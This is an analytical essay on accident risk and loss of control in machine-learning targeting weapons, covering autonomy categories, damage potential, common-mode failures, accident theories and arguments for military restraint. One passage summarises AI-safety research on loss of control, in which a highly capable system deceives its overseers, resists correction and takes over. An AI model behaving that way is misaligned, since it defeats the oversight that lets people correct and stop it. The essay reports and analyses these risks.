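# Accident Risk, Loss of Control and Military Restraint in Machine-Learning Targeting

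## What it means for a military to control a weapon

Machine-learning targeting systems are weapons and software that use a model trained on data to find, identify, select or attack targets. Several armed forces already use them, and the United States is building more. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets on the battlefield.

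A commander using these systems must choose whether to keep a person involved in each engagement. Doing so takes time and usually requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Letting the machine engage by itself is faster and works without the link, but the machine may then attack the wrong target, including the commander's own troops, with nobody in a position to stop it.

Much of the literature on machine-learning targeting concerns law and ethics. A narrower question is whether accidents and loss of control give militaries self-interested reasons to limit what machines may attack. Answering it requires some care in defining terms, because the field has no settled vocabulary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that people cannot even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

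### The steps of an engagement

An engagement runs through roughly seven steps. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe machine learning in use, in development or in prospect at nearly all of them. For a strike on a tank, the steps look like this:

| Step | What happens | Where machine learning can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sensors sweep an area | Models combine satellite, radar and intercepted data to suggest where to look |
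| Detect | An object stands out from the background | Vision models pick out vehicles in video or thermal images |
| Identify | A person or program classes the object as a tank | A classifier scores the image against the types it has learned |
| Select | The tank becomes the target | Software ranks the candidates, or picks one |
| Approve | A person authorises the attack | Software shapes what the approver sees, and in what order |
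| Fire | The weapon launches and homes in | Models time the shot and keep the tank in view |
| Assess | Someone checks the damage | Models estimate the damage from new images |

Crews launch some weapons before the search for a target begins, which affects how much control they have. A loitering munition, for example, is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Unless a data link lets the crew approve the target later, they make their last decision before the weapon has detected anything.

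### Written rules and trained models

Automated weapons long predate machine learning. A simplified rule for a ship's defensive gun might be to fire at any object that approaches faster than a set speed on a path that will cross the ship. An engineer can tell from reading this rule that the gun will let a slow drone through and fire on a friendly jet that flies fast and straight at the ship. The crew can learn about both failures before they switch the gun on.

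Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a tank looks like from above, in every light and at every angle. Developers instead collect images, label the ones that contain tanks, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model gives each new image a score, say 0.93 for "tank", and the weapon treats anything above a chosen threshold as a tank. Raising the threshold makes the weapon hit fewer tractors but miss more real tanks. Anyone can read the threshold, but no one can read the internal numbers that produce the score in the same way, so developers rely mainly on testing to learn how the model handles a tank under snow or a tractor towing a pipe.

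*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on image classifiers. The classifiers generally recognised objects about as well as people did, but they also mistook pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines for animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The strangeness of the errors troubled Scharre more than the errors themselves, because an operator cannot anticipate a mistake that no person would make. The classifiers dated from around 2015 and the researchers had built the pictures to fool them, so the experiment shows that such errors can happen but not how often they would happen in the field. Scharre grants that hand-written software can also surprise its designers once it grows long enough.

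Much depends on the training data. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with a model trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is slightly misleading, because 800,000 well-chosen stills can hold far more variety than a few hours of continuous footage. But it does show that a large frame count is little evidence that the model has been trained on the conditions it will meet.

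### Who selects the target, and who can stop the attack

Control over a weapon depends on who picks the target and on whether anyone can intervene afterwards. Weapons differ on both counts.

A **remotely piloted system** is an uncrewed vehicle that a person steers over a communications link. The best-known current examples are Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones, which pilots fly using video from the drone's camera. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US rules on autonomous weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Russian forces jammed these links constantly. The Ukrainians tried fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can cut, and last-mile autonomy, in which onboard software completes the attack if the link fails near the target.

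A **semi-autonomous weapon** engages only targets that a person has selected. People often describe this as having a human "in the loop", though that person may not be able to call the weapon back. One example is the American HARM missile, which homes in on radar emissions. A pilot judges that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. Some distance out, the missile switches on its seeker, finds the radar and destroys it. No one supervises the missile after launch, and Horowitz notes that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school.

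A **supervised autonomous weapon** selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, can work this way. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them. Such defences have been in service since the early 1980s, and Horowitz counts about 40 militaries that have fielded autonomous weapons of some kind. The person supervising may have little real control. Scharre compares the role to being a passenger who is given the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where the ability to intervene is mostly an illusion.

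A **fully autonomous weapon** selects and engages targets with no person able to intervene after launch (a human "out of the loop"). Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars. It attacks the same kind of target as the HARM, and the two could in principle carry the same sensor and targeting software. But a pilot who fires a HARM has a particular radar in mind, while a crew that launches a Harpy knows only that it will attack whatever matching radar it finds.

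**Decision-support systems** propose or rank targets, or courses of action, for people to approve, and do not fire weapons themselves. The American Maven Smart System combines many sources of intelligence into a single picture for senior commanders. Israel's Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it, scores individual people on factors such as their phone contacts and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. A person still makes the decision with all of these systems, at least formally, but critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

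The US government defines these categories slightly differently. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". This covers supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones, so the Phalanx in its automatic mode and the Harpy both count. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the specific targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A munition sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

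According to the US Congressional Research Service, these definitions depend on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without any machine learning, and a drone with an elaborate image classifier is still semi-autonomous if a person picks each target. Last-mile autonomy can fall into either category. A drone that continues towards the tank its pilot chose is semi-autonomous, while one that finds a new target after the link drops is not. The wording may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

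The department calls the outcome it most wants to avoid an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is one form. The definition fits awkwardly when an officer approves a bad recommendation from a decision-support system, because the officer intended to hit the target but was wrong about what it was.

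### What losing control means

In the military sense, operators lose control of a weapon when it no longer behaves as they intend, and the harm depends on how soon they can correct it. According to Scharre, effective control requires operators to be able to predict what the system will do where they are using it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it departs from their intentions. The cause of a failure may be ordinary, such as operator error or a coding mistake. The US list of causes also includes jamming, decoys and situations nobody foresaw.

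The US Department of Defense's older rules, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used "loss of control" more narrowly. They warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning hijacking, which can happen even if the weapon works perfectly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI-safety researchers use the term "loss of control" and finds that most mean a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system. The typical scenario is a takeover by a highly capable system whose goals differ from those of the people who built it. Such a system might deceive its overseers or resist correction. A missile can hit the wrong ship without doing either, and it has no goals beyond its homing program.

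Both senses of control involve staying in charge of the weapon in practice. Chin and colleagues say that control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. An operator who doesn't know what the weapon is doing, understands it too late, or cannot stop it has lost control, whatever the reason for the weapon's behaviour. They add that people can lose control through AI far below superhuman ability, and without the AI gaining any control itself. Their description also fits a gun that malfunctions.

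The overlap would grow if militaries handed targeting to general-purpose AI systems, because a system that resisted correction would then also command weapons. Horowitz said in 2026 that the Pentagon was not putting large language models into autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has moved closer to such a handover in decision support. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the department is building a network of AI agents for commanders, and its chief AI officer promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

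### The restraint argument and its rival

The restraint argument holds that militaries will limit autonomy in weapons, even if they care nothing for treaties or ethics, because accidents and loss of control harm their own purposes. A weapon that kills friendly troops, or starts a fight its commander did not want, is bad by military standards. Horowitz told Schneider that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries", since the lives of the people using them may depend on it. He considers armed forces conservative about weapons, and he expects testing, training and personal accountability to keep a badly unreliable drone swarm out of American service. Scharre gives an engineering reason for keeping a person involved, which is that someone who authorises each engagement can halt a failing weapon early, whereas a fully autonomous one might go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition.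 The argument still allows militaries to adopt more autonomy later, because on Horowitz's account a new weapon is ready once it performs as well as the ones already in use.

The rival argument is that competition will override caution. If one side can find and strike targets in seconds, an opponent that waits for human approval may lose its forces in the meantime, so each side has a reason to remove the person even if both would rather not. Wood and colleagues expect the human to start looking like a bottleneck in a fast air battle. Jamming adds to the pressure, since a weapon that needs no communications link can keep working through it. Horowitz himself calls last-mile autonomy an absolute necessity for forces that fight under heavy electronic attack. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says in a passage reproduced by NDTV that the speed of future war and adversaries'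 progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". On this view, militaries will fear defeat more than malfunction and will accept accidents as part of fighting.

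## How failures in autonomous weapons arise and spread

Accidents will restrain a military only if a failing weapon can do serious harm to the side that launched it. If the usual result is one wasted missile, few commanders will give up speed to avoid it. Scharre argues that the result could be far worse when a weapon attacks without a person approving each attack. He assumes the weapon works lawfully and well under most conditions, and asks what happens when it fails. The risk depends on how likely the weapon is to do something its operators did not intend, and how much damage it does before they correct it or it stops by itself.

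### Damage potential

Scharre calls this damage the weapon's damage potential and says it depends on five factors. One is inherent hazard, the harm a single mistaken attack can do. A bomber with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than a robot with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The other factors are how long a failure lasts before it is corrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach.

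He gives no formula, and the factors do not simply multiply together. A weapon cannot attack more often than its ammunition allows, or hit more wrong targets than there are within its reach. A rough formula that respects both limits is:

damage potential = h × min(r × t, m, n)

Here h is the harm from one mistaken attack, r is attacks per hour, t is the hours until someone corrects the fault, m is the number of munitions on board, and n is the number of wrong targets within reach. "Min" means the smallest of the three quantities in brackets.

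A hypothetical drone has six missiles, can attack every ten minutes, and is in an area with more than six friendly radars. It makes two mistaken attacks if its crew stops it after 20 minutes, and six if nobody can stop it.

A person who can intervene shortens the time a failure continues, but rarely to zero. If the weapon fires much faster than its supervisor can react, it can still do a lot of damage even with a crew watching.

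A failing weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits the disarmament researcher John Borrie with observing that an armed machine that ignores commands would resemble an accidental minefield. Friendly forces would have to stay away from it, possibly over a large area.

### The same fault in four weapons

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre compares four ways to attack enemy radars. Two use existing weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. The other two use hypothetical drones that would fire missiles like the HARM and return to base. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting software, and that a fault in the software makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

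| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time in the air | Mistaken attacks before anyone can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A pilot | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote controller, for each attack | Hours, but minutes for each missile | One per approval |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One per launch, anywhere in a wide area |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

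With the HARM, the fault matters only if a wrong object is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is on. After a mistake, the pilot can stop firing them. A Harpy with the same fault searches for more than 33 times as long and over a much larger area, so it is more likely to find something it should not attack. Each Harpy can still destroy only one object, and the crew can stop launching them after the first mistake, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

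The semi-autonomous drone searches as widely as the Harpy, but when it finds a radar, it sends the location to a controller, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and waits for approval. A mistaken approval releases one missile, and the controller can refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone doesn't wait for approval, so it could roam for thousands of miles and attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

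Scharre notes that requiring a controller to approve the semi-autonomous drone's attacks protects people only if the controller has enough information to make a real decision. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "enemy radar", the controller will probably repeat the software's mistake, much as a Patriot missile crew did in 2003 when it approved an attack on a British jet. Even then, the controller can stop the drone after learning of the first mistake.

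Commanders would also use the drones differently from the munitions. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because nobody can get it back. A drone that returns to base can patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If it is fully autonomous, it might correctly identify an enemy radar and start the fighting by attacking it when its commanders wanted no attack.

### Why shared software matters

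Copies of a weapon can fail at the same time because they run the same software. A fault in one is probably present in all of them, as is any weakness that a hacker finds. Soldiers vary more. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake, and he regards this variety as a protection against mass failure.

Shared faults can make machines more dangerous than people even if machines err no more often. If 100 operators each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently of one another, one errs on average, and the chance that ten or more err together is below one in ten million. If 100 weapons share a fault that appears 1% of the time and affects them all, the average is still one error, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. An army can plan for a steady rate of isolated mistakes, but it might not survive losing all the air defences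 on a front in one afternoon.

In most real cases, weapons' errors are neither independent nor identical. If n weapons each err with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two weapons' errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the number typically falls from its average. For 100 weapons that each err 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. A ρ of only 0.1 raises it to 3.3.

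Operators are not fully independent of one another, since they share training, doctrine and displays. Weapons with a common fault fail together only under the conditions that trigger it. A model that mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks will not make that error when there is no snow. In war, though, an enemy who discovers the trigger can try to supply it everywhere at once, for instance with images designed to fool the model.

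When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their onboard computer systems all shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

In a common-mode failure, one event disables several parts that seemed independent. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 backup generators in 2011, which would have been plenty if they had failed one at a time. A tsunami more than 40 feet high went over the plant's 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of them.

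Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at once could do. Fifty of the hypothetical drones described earlier could make 300 mistaken attacks between them if they all encountered the trigger and had enough wrong targets within reach.

### How likely a failure is

Damage potential would matter less if engineers could show that failures were rare enough to ignore. Tests can mislead because a weapon may have many chances to fail. Scharre imagines a weapon that avoids fratricide 99.99% of the time. Officials might reasonably call it safe, but if it encountered friendly forces millions of times during a campaign, it would attack them hundreds of times.

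Estimates of rare failures also vary widely. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

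Ordinary software also contains errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most of them may never matter. NASA reduced the space shuttle's errors to about zero, but the shuttle had only some 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked them by a method too laborious for larger programs. Counting lines is even less informative for a learned model, because its behaviour depends mostly on its training.

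### Normal accidents

Many accidents have no single cause that a tester could have found. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why in his theory of normal accidents, for which the textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. The accidents are "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

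Scharre describes the accident at Three Mile Island. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its core went on producing heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

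All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. They had about 2,000 alarms in the control room and no way to know which instruments to trust.

For a weapon, the time to correction can therefore be long even when the crew has a working off switch. They must first recognize that the weapon is failing, and some of their attempts to help may make things worse. Scharre proposes loosening the coupling by having a person approve each attack. Like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, this step is meant to keep one failure from leading directly to the next.

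Extra safety devices can make accidents more likely. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that backups add parts, and therefore interactions that nobody planned. Backups also encourage people to take more risks. Adding a human to supervise a machine, or a machine to check a human, can fail for the same reasons if neither has clear information about what the other is doing.

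One weakness of normal accident theory as a guide to policy is that it implies accidents will happen "eventually" but gives no rate. A military may accept a system that it expects to cause one mass fratricide in 50 years of use, but it will not accept one in every campaign. Perrow advised weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and giving up some systems altogether. That comparison requires accident probabilities, which his theory implies nobody can estimate well.

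### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that have fewer accidents than their dangerous work would suggest, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres. In their theory of high-reliability organisations, they argue that good management can make hazardous technology very safe. People in these organisations worry constantly about failure. They train all the time, study near misses, and let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it, regardless of rank.

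The US Navy's submarine force is the best military example of preventing accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that set strict rules for design, materials, construction and testing. Scharre quotes an admiral who told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost only one submarine since the programme began, and that SUBSAFE had not certified it.

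The safety record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is strong evidence that organisation affects accident risk, but a submarine force is small, specialised and closely supervised. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Scharre considers it effectively impossible to hold every user of autonomous weapons, across many services and countries, to the SUBSAFE standard.

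UNIDIR worries instead that safety always competes with other aims. A commander who wants surprise may order radio silence, and then nobody can watch the weapon or shut it down. Weapons that behave predictably are easier to supervise, but the enemy can also predict them. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose comparison of the two theories UNIDIR reproduces, adds that organisations often learn badly from accidents because people deny responsibility and file faulty reports.

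The high-reliability approach may also weaken the protection that Scharre sees in human variety. UNIDIR describes high-reliability organisations as trying to reduce the differences between operators. Uniform training should make each operator err less often, but the remaining errors are more likely to be the same across operators. This trade-off is usually worthwhile, but well-drilled crews who all trust the same display are less independent than the 100 operators in the example above.

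### Faults from the design stage

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both theories start too late. They concentrate on what happens after a military has a system in service, but officials and contractors make many of the important decisions years earlier. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that assigned 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the stage when engineers develop the concept.

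The Pentagon has usually bought software using the waterfall model, in which each stage follows the one before. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, testers examine it, and the military puts it into service. The people who will operate the system have little say until the end.

In what he calls software development lifecycle theory, Ding describes three ways in which designing a system without early input from its operators leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing displays and controls because they do not know how people will use them under stress. They also miss dangers that an operator would have pointed out. When testing does reveal a problem, the military may field the system anyway because changing the design would cost too much or take too long.

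In one case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new steering system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. In its backup mode, crew members at different stations could take over the steering, and they became confused about who controlled which propeller. The people who modernised the system had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how humans use machines. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

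Both older theories explain part of this. The system was needlessly complex and the strait was crowded, as Perrow would expect. The crew was exhausted and poorly trained, which no high-reliability organisation would allow. But the captain had got used to running the system in backup mode, which switched off built-in safeguards. He did this partly because he did not understand some of the system's automatic functions. High-reliability theorists generally see it as a strength when experienced people work around the rules. Here, bad design prompted a workaround that made the ship more dangerous.

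The other accidents Ding discusses are the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and the Patriot fratricides of 2003. He contrasts all three with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run supplied the tool that scheduled the flights. Kessel Run develops software in short cycles with constant advice from users. The tool began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle, and the team repaired it within 12 hours with help from people in the operations centre.

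The McCain case shows convincingly that early design choices can cause an accident. The evidence for the general theory is weaker. Kabul was a single operation, as Ding acknowledges, and the software scheduled aircraft rather than firing at them. All four cases are American. The waterfall model was the Pentagon's normal method, so it presumably also produced most of the military software that never caused an accident. Three accidents therefore cannot show how much the method raises the risk.

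### What the theories predict for learned systems

None of the three theories was developed for machine learning, and they lead to different expectations about it. Normal accident theory is the most pessimistic. UNIDIR observed in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a trained network would behave. A single network often performs the whole task, so little can catch an error partway through. Normal accident theory therefore implies that militaries should expect failures that surprise them, and should hesitate before connecting a learned model directly to a trigger.

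Perrow's ideas about interaction help explain what happens when one component's error reaches other parts of the weapon. They are not needed to explain the error itself, such as a classifier mistaking a tractor for a tank. Suppose the classifier makes that mistake under three conditions, each tolerable alone: the radio link has just failed, a rule allows the weapon to continue without it, and the list of friendly positions is an hour old.

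High-reliability theory suggests that good crews could keep accidents few by learning how a model tends to behave. They would need to see its small mistakes before it makes a large one, which is hard when a munition flies out of contact and destroys itself along with whatever it hits. The crew's experience also becomes less useful each time engineers retrain the model, because the new version may fail in different places. UNIDIR doubts that a "culture of reliability" among operators is enough for weapons that work mostly out of their sight.

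Ding expects AI in weapons to repeat the failures of older software unless the Pentagon changes how it buys software. Early decisions about a learned model include which images to collect, which kinds of error to tolerate and what the person approving an attack will see. If Ding is right, two militaries could use similar models and have different accident rates, depending on how early their operators took part in these decisions. That prediction is easier to test than Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable.

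The short development cycles that Ding favours carry a risk for weapons that share software. An update can correct a fault in every copy overnight, but it can also introduce a new fault into every copy. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating suits the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command and control.

A newer approach may help engineers find problems that older methods miss. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from safety engineering to AI. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, sensors, actuators and processes, then looks for ways control could fail. Traditional methods look mainly for broken parts, but Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can become dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. They do not discuss weapons, and their method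 identifies how accidents could happen but does not estimate how often they will.

### Whether the wider targeting process keeps the risk low

Scharre's comparison concerns a weapon and the person who launches it. In practice, many other people influence an attack before the weapon and its operator are in place. They write the rules of engagement, gather intelligence, plan the operation and decide which weapons to send. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a study for the American research organisation CNA, argues that popular fears about AI in war don't take this process into account, and that the risks people fear are low.

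That verdict covers only four fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In the same study, Lewis describes mistaken attacks on civilians and friendly forces as "serious and immediate risks". He therefore disagrees with Scharre more about where to control the danger than about the danger itself.

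CNA (2018) argues that human approval is a weak safeguard by itself. Mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. Steps taken before the decision to strike, which CNA calls a safety net, helped in Afghanistan. From 2009, commanders studied what normal life looked like in an area and positioned troops so that they would have less need of artillery and air strikes. Civilian casualties fell, without apparent harm to the missions.

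The figures on human error complicate Scharre's comparison of four weapons, which gives every weapon the same fault. Suppose a semi-autonomous drone makes one mistaken attack in every 100 missions, while a fully autonomous drone fails on only one mission in 1,000 but makes six mistaken attacks when it does. The semi-autonomous drone averages 0.01 mistaken attacks per mission and the autonomous one 0.006. A military that judges by average losses should prefer the autonomous drone, but one that fears the worst case may not, especially if 50 of the drones could fail together. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than people do, but he is concerned about rare disasters, which averages obscure.

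Planners can also reduce the damage potential by sending the drone where there are no friendly radars, loading fewer missiles or limiting its time in the air. CNA recommends starting in places where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water. These precautions would make even the fully autonomous drone much safer, as long as the planners' information stayed correct after launch.

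Safeguards work only if people keep using them. CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan had civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their sharp cameras and precise weapons. It blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief that such capable aircraft needed less careful procedures. The figure covers one period of one war, and people controlled those drones remotely, but it suggests that militaries may relax their precautions when a new weapon looks precise.

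The process also has less influence once a weapon is out of contact. Most of the Afghan improvements came from making decisions under less immediate pressure, which the war often allowed time for. Lewis points out that misunderstandings in military operations usually do no harm because people keep talking and sort them out. They have less opportunity to do this when a weapon operates without communications, and there may be no human operator to resolve any conflicting information it receives.

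## Why militaries might keep control, and why they might give it up

The damage a failing weapon could do will restrain a military only if the military expects to suffer for it. Michael Horowitz thinks that militaries usually do expect this. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examined two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject.

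### Horowitz's case for restraint

Horowitz (2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The article is about nuclear weapons, but most of its premises apply to any weapon.

Horowitz's central premise is that militaries want weapons that work. An obvious objection is that armed forces everywhere rely on computer networks with known security holes. Horowitz replies that such a network performs well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm can fail with no enemy involved, because its training data were poor or because someone used it in the wrong setting.

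This premise is strongest for weapons used near friendly troops. A ship's defensive gun that fires at the wrong aircraft may kill friendly aircrew. A munition sent 100 kilometres behind enemy lines will probably not hit friendly troops, so its mistakes harm civilians or waste the munition. A remotely piloted drone that crashes whenever the enemy jams its link is also unreliable, even if it never hits the wrong target, so a military that cares only about reliability may still choose more autonomy.

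Horowitz also relies on personal responsibility. He told Schneider that US law and treaty obligations require a person to answer for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous missile. An officer who could be punished for a fratricide has good reason to distrust a poorly tested weapon. But officers also answer for lost battles, and a commander who left an autonomous weapon switched off when it could have saved a unit will have to explain why. Horowitz adds that the procedures, training and incentives that restrain people in the field may not apply to senior leaders. He worries more about those leaders trusting decision-support tools too much than about the weapons themselves.

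The last premise is that military institutions are cautious. Modern armed forces test new systems strictly, and Horowitz describes the difficulty of validating AI as a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. Militaries are most cautious with their most destructive weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

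Caution can also lead to bad decisions. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, although the newer designs were mature. Their army probably fought worse as a result. This case shows that a cautious institution may reject a good weapon, but it does not show that caution will keep unsafe weapons out of use.

Even critics of autonomous weapons accept that militaries have an incentive for restraint. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, write that the risk of fratricide too fast for anyone to stop encourages militaries to keep people in the decision chain. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, makes the same point but still calls for a ban, because he expects that states will need an agreement to hold back. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong this incentive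 is compared with the advantages of speed and of operating without a radio link.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Horowitz allows that militaries may misjudge new technology, and he describes a cycle with three stages. In the early enthusiasm, people overestimate the technology, and automation bias makes them less likely to catch its errors. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust while engineers keep improving the technology, until people trust it less than they should. Eventually, experience brings their expectations into line with its performance.

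He illustrates the period of under-trust with a survey from about a decade ago, in which soldiers who called in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when both had the same capabilities.

If the cycle is right, militaries are least cautious when the weapons are least reliable. They would still learn restraint from accidents, but only after people had died, and they might remain cautious after the fault had been fixed. Horowitz thinks the greatest danger comes when enthusiasm is high enough for a military to field an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems. Militaries would not field such systems if progress were very slow, and very fast progress might fix the problems before they caused much harm.

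The cycle is a sketch rather than a measured pattern, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through it. It may also fit machine-learning systems badly, because developers can retrain a targeting model every few weeks, while a rifle stays the same as soldiers learn its faults. The trust that crews develop in one version of a model may be too high for the next.

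### How security affects the choice

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, often with submarines, which are hard to find. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is in this capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects its weapons to survive can take time to check a warning, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first half-hour may want a system that responds without its leaders.

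The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. By most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send rockets to transmit the order. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He made a similar argument earlier at an event described in *Risky Business*, a publication of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

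The evidence for this claim is thin. Horowitz acknowledges that AI use in nuclear forces is too recent to test it. His main current example is Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a long-range underwater drone that may or may not exist in working form. He attributes that interest to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weak, which is different from doubting that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

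The same reasoning applies to conventional war. An army that expects to lose most of its aircraft on the first morning has less to gain by waiting for human approval than one that expects to survive the first week of fighting.

Political systems may also matter. Autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robotic forces run by a few loyalists from a central command post would reduce that danger. Horowitz therefore thinks autocracies may accept more risk with AI, despite their dislike of delegating power. Such a ruler might let machines make more of the decisions that soldiers now make in order to keep control of the armed forces.

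### The pressure to cut testing

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that competition can outweigh military caution. In his view, a military that fears falling behind may shorten its testing and field weapons prone to accidents. If its rivals do the same, all of them end up with less safe weapons and none gains a lasting lead.

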